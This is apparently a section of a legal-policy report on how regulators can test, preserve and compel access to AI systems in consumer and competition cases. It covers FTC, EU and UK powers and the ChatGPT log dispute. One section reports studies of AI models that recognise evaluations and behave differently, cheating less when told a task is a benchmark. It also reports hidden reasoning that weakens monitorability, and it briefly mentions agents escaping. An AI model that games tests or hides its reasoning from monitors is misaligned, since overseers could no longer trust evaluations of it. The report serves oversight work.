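A company has even more freedom to shape explanations. Godinot and colleagues list several earlier studies in which researchers altered a model's explanations to conceal discrimination. A company can also choose among honestly produced explanations, since surrogate models and circuits both vary with the analyst's settings. An authority should give little weight to a company's explanation unless it predicts something the authority can test.

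Pre-registration is the obvious remedy for selective analysis. An expert writes down the question, the prompts and the method before she sees any results, and gives a dated copy to someone else. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in fields such as insurance, hiring and expert evidence, and found none that required this. They consider it a small burden for a single analysis, and most tests that an authority would run for a case are single analyses. It suits products less well, because companies keep changing them for legitimate reasons. Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions of products, so that a dispute about a decision made in March concerns the version that made it.

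Pre-registration doesn't prevent an expert from running the test privately, seeing the answer and then registering a plan that she knows will succeed. Requiring her to disclose earlier tests, as English courts do with surveys, would make this riskier but not impossible.

### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected emissions tests, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of each of the six models it examined, with scores above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance.

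The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published newer results in December 2026. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

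A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and carry on as before, so the 96% is not the share of runs in which the model behaved differently. Anthropic has published a measure closer to what a court would want to know. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, tools that read the model's internal state linked test awareness to a concrete choice. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic says little about the effect's size or direction.

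A model that recognises a test may behave worse rather than better, because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its results substantially. A false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one.

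A small experiment with another company's model fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative. The line also told the model what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had an effect. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing written statements of test awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open models.

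None of these experiments involved shopping. A request for a kettle under €40 looks like something a customer would type, but a long series of identical listings with different sellers' names does not. A test for manipulation is probably even easier to recognise, since a conversation written to tempt a chatbot into flattery often reads like a test.

Kaur points out that if a model changes its behaviour by adopting one policy for everything it takes to be a test, all the results depend on that policy, which limits how much a bigger sample can establish. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue a finding about a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

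An authority's best remedy is to compare the test with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Suppose the assistant recommends the house brand in 54% of test conversations. The retailer would have a good argument that the test exaggerated the problem if the figure for comparable conversations in its logs were 50%, but could hardly argue this if it were 61%. Without logs, the evaluator can base her prompts on real requests and send them through the public service at an ordinary pace.

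Reading the model's written reasoning for signs of test awareness is less dependable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when they were told about a monitor. It also says that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. A thought about being tested might therefore never appear in a log. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's post, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

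An evaluator with access to a model's internals may be able to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how researchers changed a model's activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. But they knew its ordinary behaviour because they had trained it to treat tests differently. An authority wouldn't know the model's ordinary behaviour, and the company could argue that the intervention had created the behaviour seen in the test.

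### Preserving the system and testing it together

A preserved copy of the March assistant would help a great deal in explaining why the retailer got a different result in September. An evaluator could run the March and September versions on the same day with the same prompts. If only the March version favoured the house brand, the retailer had changed the product. If both did, the retailer's test was probably flawed.

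If neither reproduced the original finding, that finding might have been a fluke, or the copy might be incomplete. The authority can also check the copy against the answers it saved in March. If the assistant chose the house brand in 54% of those answers and the supposed copy chooses it 41% of the time with the same prompts, the copy may not be the system shoppers used.

Repeating a result requires saving the model's weights along with the standing instructions, the software that draws up the shortlist, the product catalogue with that day's prices, and the settings that control randomness. If the assistant searched the web, the pages it found must be saved too. The retailer may not have the weights if it rents the model from another company, which could retire that version at any time. An authority's legal powers determine whether it can order either company to keep a copy.

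Even a perfect copy will not repeat every answer word for word. Jack and colleagues cite research showing that commercial models gave different answers to identical prompts even with the randomness setting at zero. They also cite work that traces some of the variation to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The parties should therefore agree beforehand how close two rates must be to count as the same result.

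Joint testing by both sides' experts can remove many of these disputes. In the Trivago case, the experts worked from the same data and agreed on the main figures, so the judge could concentrate on what the figures meant. To test the assistant, each expert could contribute half the prompts, and both could watch the same run. The retailer would learn some of the authority's methods, so the authority should hold back some prompts until the run begins.

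The experts should agree on the method before either sees a result. Chou and colleagues tested an automated way of settling disagreements between two models, which uses known outcomes to correct whichever model fits them worse. It usually resolved the disagreement, but the decision was reversed two to seven times as often when one side had picked a model for that purpose as when the model was picked at random. A judge who takes the midpoint between two experts' positions might similarly reward the more selective expert.

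### The record an authority should keep

Almost everything a company could challenge later is easy to record on the day of the test and hard to reconstruct afterwards. An authority should keep:

- the plan, with proof of its date, including the smallest gap that would count as favouritism and the number of prompts needed to detect it
- every prompt, how the evaluator chose it, and any prompts she dropped, with her reasons
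- the exact service tested, including the version name if there is one, the type of account, its location and history, the settings, and the time of each request
- every answer in full, including refusals, errors and runs that found nothing, with copies of any web pages the assistant cited
- the scoring rules, the version of any AI judge, and a sample that people scored without knowing which seller's name the assistant had seen
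- the analysis code and the within-prompt correlation, so that the other side can recalculate the intervals
- the results of any comparison between the public service and a version that the company supplied
- a log of what the company knew about the test and when it knew it
- a digital fingerprint of all these files, lodged with a court or another third party, so that nobody can change them later without detection

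## What access authorities can compel

An authority can keep careful records of its own tests, but the retailer holds the logs, the standing instructions and perhaps the weights. Authorities in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom can all compel companies to hand over records, but far fewer clearly have the power to order a company to run a new test. The main provisions don't mention model weights, so an authority that wants them has to argue that they count as data, electronic files or part of an algorithm.

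### The FTC and the states

The FTC's main tool is the civil investigative demand. *Explaining civil investigative demand* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an order for documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit. The FTC can send one to anyone who may hold relevant material, so it could reach both the retailer and the company that supplies its model. The statute's definition of documentary material includes "logs, electronic files, or other data or data compilations stored in any medium". That definition seems broad enough for chat logs, code and weights, but it doesn't clearly cover live queries or tests that nobody has run yet. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

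The FTC has used this power on the developers of language models. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). It asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials and privacy policies. An authority needs both kinds of document in a deception case, because it has to compare what a company promised with what it did. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives twelve days later, and that individuals at other AI companies received similar demands. Neither report mentions a demand for weights or for access to run tests.

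Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can order companies to file "reports or answers in writing to specific questions", even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. It asked, among other things, how they measured and monitored harm to children. Answering such an order may require a company to compile figures it has never compiled before, so this is the closest the FTC comes to ordering a measurement, although the company still does the measuring itself.

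State attorneys general have similar powers under their own laws. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to produce "documents, records, or responses" for an investigation under the state's deceptive trade practices law. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general served a broader subpoena on the company. It covers advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, and model sycophancy, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. If OpenAI has run experiments on what keeps people chatting, this subpoena may well cover the results, which would be better evidence of manipulation than an outside benchmark.

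### California's complaint about OpenAI's answers

A subpoena is of little use if the company produces little in response. California served one on OpenAI on 29 September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued seven weeks later over the escape of OpenAI's agents. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. The state says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

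OpenAI replied, in a statement Smalley quotes, that it has engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so. The statement doesn't directly address what it sent in response to the subpoenas. Seven weeks is a short time to answer a broad subpoena, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's answers were adequate.

California has also gained stronger powers by suing, because its rules of civil procedure let a party inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's electronic information.

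### Discovery in US courts

The federal rules are almost the same. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side may "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information that the other side controls, and Rule 45 extends this to third parties, such as the supplier of the retailer's model. These rules give authorities their strongest US power to study a model, because an authority's expert could run her own requests on a copy of the assistant, or remove an ownership signal from its activations and see what changes.

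An authority normally gets discovery only after it has sued, so it must base its decision to sue on outside tests, documents and testimony. The information it requests in discovery must also be relevant and proportional to the needs of the case, and the company can dispute both points at every step.

### The European Union

Article 21 of the DMA lets the European Commission require "access to any data and algorithms of undertakings and information about testing", along with explanations of them. If the Commission had designated the retailer's marketplace, the information about testing would include the retailer's own experiments on shoppers. It is less clear whether the Commission could order a new experiment. Under Article 23, officials can inspect a company's premises and require "access to and explanations on its organisation, functioning, IT system, algorithms". They could presumably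 ask an engineer to demonstrate the assistant and record the explanation. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission relied on written requests for information in its 2026 Google Search case, and it does not appear to have used Article 21 or 23 to examine a language model.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its prohibitions include manipulative interface design. Article 69 gives the Commission much the same inspection powers as the DMA, and Article 72 lets it order "access to, and explanations relating to, its databases and algorithms". In January 2025 the Commission used its DSA powers to request access to some of the social network X's technical interfaces so that it could study how posts spread. A year later it ordered X to keep all internal documents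 about the chatbot Grok until the end of 2026. That order is the clearest public example of the Commission using these powers on a language model, although it only required X to preserve records.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to offering access to a model itself, but mostly for other purposes:

- Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, such as hiring software. They can get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties on most of these systems to December 2027, and a shopping assistant would not normally be high-risk anyway.
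- Article 91 lets the Commission request documentation and any further information it needs from the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini.
- Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate such a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a model.

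The Commission has been able to enforce its powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, but no evaluation under Article 92 appears to be public. The 2026 amendments made the AI Office responsible for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would probably supervise the retailer's assistant if the retailer had trained the underlying model itself, and a national authority would if the retailer had rented it.

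An authority can't simply use these powers for a competition case. The AI Office can use its powers only to check compliance with the AI Act or investigate systemic risk, and the Commission can generally use information it collected under the DMA only for DMA purposes. However, national authorities that supervise AI systems must report each year anything they find that may interest competition authorities. A competition authority could then use its own powers to request the underlying records.

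### The United Kingdom's power to require a test

The UK has the clearest power to order a test. Under section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA can require a person to "obtain or generate information", including by requiring them "to perform a specified demonstration or test". For example, the CMA could write 1,000 paired shopping requests and tell a company to run them.

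It can also require a company to vary its usual conduct for some or all users. This would allow a randomised experiment on real customers, which could have settled the dispute over drivers' earnings in the Kakao case. Haupt's protocol for detecting self-preferencing also needs such an experiment, with rankings randomised for a small share of traffic. The power to order a test could also support a method proposed by Godinot and colleagues, which hides an auditor's questions in a larger set and assumes that a regulator can make the company answer the whole set.

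If a designated company or one under investigation for a breach doesn't comply with a notice, the CMA can observe the test on site or remotely. It can appoint a "skilled person" to write a technical report and make the company pay for it. Under the Act, anyone who knows or suspects that a breach investigation is likely must not destroy, falsify or conceal relevant information without a reasonable excuse. That duty would probably cover the March version of the assistant if the retailer expected an investigation, although the Act doesn't mention models.

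These powers serve the CMA's work on companies with "strategic market status", meaning very large firms it has designated for particular digital activities. Google's 2025 designation in general search includes AI Overviews and AI Mode, so the CMA could in principle order tests of both, though it does not appear to have done so. An ordinary consumer case against a mid-sized retailer would fall under older information powers, which don't include an express power to order a test.

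| Power | Records and logs | New queries or tests | Code and weights | Known use on an AI model or its developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | Yes | No express power | Probably, as stored data | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 |
| FTC 6(b) order | Through written reports | The company may have to compile new figures | Unlikely | Seven chatbot companies, 2025 |
| State subpoenas | Yes | Usually not | Varies by state | OpenAI, 2026 |
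| US court discovery | Yes | Yes | Yes, if proportionate | ChatGPT logs, 2025 |
| DMA Articles 21 and 23 | Yes | Existing test results; new tests unclear | Probably, as data and algorithms | None known |
| DSA Articles 69 and 72 | Yes | Unclear | Probably, as databases and algorithms | Order to keep records about Grok, 2026 |
| AI Act Article 74 | Yes, with training data | Yes, for high-risk systems | Code as a last resort | None known |
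| AI Act Articles 91 and 92 | Yes | Yes | Code; probably weights | None known |
| UK 2024 Act, section 69 | Yes | Yes, expressly | Probably, as information | None known |

### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The best example of a court ordering access to a language model's outputs comes from a copyright case. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles. They wanted to use ChatGPT conversations, of which OpenAI had tens of billions, to find out how often the chatbot had reproduced or drawn on their work.

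The publishers suing OpenAI over copyright first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. OpenAI removed identifying details from the sample, then proposed to search it and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. She thought that even conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could matter to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

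An authority should ask for complete samples. If a retailer handed over only the conversations in which its assistant recommended the house brand, the authority could not calculate how often the assistant did so.

OpenAI also objected that the order would invade its users' privacy. Wang relied on three safeguards: the much smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the parties can use the logs. She also wondered why OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying all 20 million conversations if it never meant to produce them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026.

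A commentary, TagTeam's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, calls the protective order and the de-identification "nonsense", because researchers have often traced supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. The objection seems stronger for chatbot conversations than for most records, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, jobs and marriages, and deleting a name may not hide who they are. Shopping conversations are usually less revealing, though a request for a pregnancy test or a wheelchair can also disclose something private.

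The dispute continued after the order. Сизов reports that OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, allegedly so heavily redacted that the court called it unusable. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and hiding for two years that it had tools for searching them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They say an OpenAI engineer testified that the company had collected about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use before the Times sued. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. If the allegations are true, the publishers negotiated over a sample of 20 million without knowing that a larger one already existed. An authority can reduce the risk of this happening by questioning an engineer about the company's datasets and search tools before negotiating a sample.

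In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its own expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in logs of 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.8 if the sample was random. Verbatim copying is rare on these figures, as OpenAI argues, but at the same rate 20 billion similar conversations would contain about 24,000 copies. The count depends on what the expert treated as verbatim. The publishers also allege that OpenAI replaced millions of the logs they had asked for, and if it did, the sample may not have been random.

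Judge Stein has not yet decided whether the training was fair use. He approved the filing of 56 briefs from outside groups in early November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

### How secure inspection works

Some material is too valuable to copy and send to an opponent. Federal Rule 26(c) lets a judge order that a trade secret "not be revealed or be revealed only in a specified way". For source code, the order usually lets a few approved experts read it in a locked room, on a computer without internet access, and print a limited number of pages. OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement for its training data in a suit by authors.

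Inspection on the company's own machines puts the experts' work at risk. In November 2024 the news publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased data from one of the virtual machines the publishers' experts were using to search the training data. OpenAI recovered most of it, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the experts had to redo much of the work. An expert inspecting the retailer's model should therefore be able to save her code and results where the retailer can't change them.

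Inspection in a locked room works better for source code than for model weights. An expert would learn little from reading billions of numbers, so she would have to run the model, and a large model needs specialised computers that the company probably owns. To test whether an ownership signal affects the model's recommendations, she would need to load her own software, record activations and take the results away. The protective order would have to allow this, and it should prevent the company from watching which experiments she tries first.

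Trade secrecy is more often a reason to control access than to refuse it. Federal law bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets, and the EU statutes have their own confidentiality rules. But a company accused of a violation also has a right to see the evidence against it. If that evidence includes competitors' data, their trade secrets need protection too, and the company's lawyers may be allowed to see the data only in a data room. Google complained about that arrangement in its response to the European Commission.

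### Privilege, proportionality and location

Privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice, and US law also protects material that a party prepares for litigation. If the retailer's lawyers commissioned a test of the assistant because they expected an investigation, the retailer might be able to withhold the report. It could not use privilege to withhold the model's ordinary logs. The CMA cannot use its powers under the UK Act to obtain privileged communications. In EU competition investigations, advice from a company's in-house lawyers is not privileged, so the retailer may have to give the European Commission a report that it could withhold in the US.

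Privilege can also protect outsiders who test a model. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California ruled that a group of authors did not have to disclose the prompts their lawyers had used to test ChatGPT, except those that produced the results in their complaint. An authority might also be able to keep its own failed runs secret, but a judge would then have good reason to give its test less weight.

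Whether a demand for conversations is proportionate should depend on how rare the alleged behaviour is. A random sample of 10,000 conversations can estimate how often an assistant recommends the house brand to within about one percentage point, so an authority investigating favouritism would struggle to justify demanding 20 million. But OpenAI's expert found verbatim outputs at a rate of 1.2 per million conversations, and a sample of 100,000 would have had only about an 11% chance of containing even one. A state looking for dangerous medical advice that a chatbot gives very rarely could therefore reasonably ask for far more conversations than a state measuring a common bias.

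The UK Act covers information stored abroad, but not premises, equipment or individuals outside the country. The CMA could therefore require the retailer to provide records from a server in Oregon, but could not send officials to inspect the server. McQuail, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* that the CMA's powers over foreign companies had faced legal challenges, and that the 2024 Act lets it send requests to anyone under a competition investigation or with a "UK connection".

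If the retailer rents its model, an authority would have to send the supplier a separate demand for the weights, and a supplier in a country with no duty to cooperate might ignore it.

An authority also needs people who can analyse the material it obtains. If it demands all logs and weights, a team of engineers may need months to find anything in them. The UK's skilled-person reports help with the cost, and EU law lets the Commission bring in outside experts. But an authority that asks for more than its staff can examine gives the company a good argument that the demand was disproportionate.

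### How much access an investigation needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) is the best-known argument for inside access. They argue that auditors with only outside access will miss rare failures, can't study a system's parts separately and often get unreliable explanations. Inside access allows stronger attacks on a model, closer examination of its computations, and fine-tuning that may bring out hidden abilities. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data, code and internal test results.

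To address companies' fear of leaks, researchers have suggested that an auditor could run white-box methods through a special interface without receiving a copy of the weights, or could work in a secure facility under a confidentiality agreement. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" in Article 92 of the EU AI Act could cover such an interface, and US protective orders already resemble the secure-facility arrangement.

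Casper and colleagues wrote about audits that look for any serious problem in a model. An authority often has a narrower question, and later experiments suggest it may then need less access. Goyal and colleagues found access to a model's internals more useful for catching falsified answers than for measuring a gap between groups, and the best tools in *AuditBench* did not need the weights. These results support asking first for good logs and the ability to run many queries, and asking for weights only if the company's explanation depends on them or the authority suspects cheating.

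The number of queries can itself be a serious obstacle. According to Rawal and colleagues, SHAP by default needs 500 additional queries to explain one prediction, and LIME, a similar method, needs 5,000. Explaining 1,000 recommendations with SHAP would take half a million queries, which a public service might well block. Rule of Thumb doesn't need these additional queries, so a civil investigative demand for logs would be enough to use it.

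In competition and consumer cases, the strongest part of Casper and colleagues' argument is the part about "outside-the-box" access. To show purpose, authorities most often need standing instructions, training plans and internal test results, which they can obtain under nearly all of the powers described above.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares these staff to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential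 information and request delays.

These evaluators could become valuable witnesses because they can see internal messages and unreleased models, and don't depend on what a company chooses to send in response to a subpoena. An authority could also use their published reports to decide which documents to demand. An agreement between the company and an evaluator can limit what the evaluator publishes, but it generally can't override a subpoena. An authority could therefore ask the company or the evaluator for the unredacted report, and for a list of what the company removed and why.

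But these evaluators look for dangerous abilities and loss of control, and the agreed scope of an evaluation may not include whether a shopping assistant favours its owner. Their work is much closer to California's case, which depends on how OpenAI supervised its experiments. A redaction could also remove the detail that matters most in a legal case, such as the name of the manager who approved a launch.

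The comparison with bank examiners is weak on legal privilege. A US statute allows a bank to show its regulator a lawyer's advice without losing privilege. A company that shared the same advice with METR, a private organisation, might lose that protection, so a careful legal department would keep embedded evaluators away from such material.

Employees may also become more careful about what they say. An engineer who tells a METR researcher that a product launched despite a bad test result may be talking to a future witness. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation already extends to METR. If people inside the companies stop speaking frankly, evaluators will learn less about safety and authorities will gain little. The effect may be modest, because an authority can already subpoena the engineer's own messages, but conversations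 are easier to keep off the record than messages.

An authority could limit the harm by asking the company for the original test results first, and turning to embedded evaluators only if the company withheld the results or disputed what they meant. Evaluators could help by recording facts separately from what individuals told them in confidence, so that they could hand over only the facts. However, no US law gives evaluators a general right to keep what they were told confidential.

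### Legal protection for independent auditors

Auditors whom a company has not invited may need fake accounts, automated queries or scraping, all of which the company's terms of service may forbid. In 2021 Facebook shut the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts with data from volunteers. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the FTC, but an FTC official replied that the settlement did not require the shutdown.

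US courts have reduced the risk of criminal charges for outside researchers who test online services. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), brought by researchers who wanted to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination, a federal court held that breaking a website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Act exempts lawful investigations by law enforcement agencies, but not academics whose results an authority might later want to use. A company can still close an auditor's account or sue for breach of contract.

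*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A voluntary promise would be useful, but a company could withdraw it or decide that a study of its commercial bias doesn't count as safety research.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks. Researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. But these rights cover only research on systemic risks in the EU, and only on designated services. A computer scientist who wanted to test a mid-sized retailer's assistant for favouritism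 would still need the retailer to allow it, or an authority willing to run the test.
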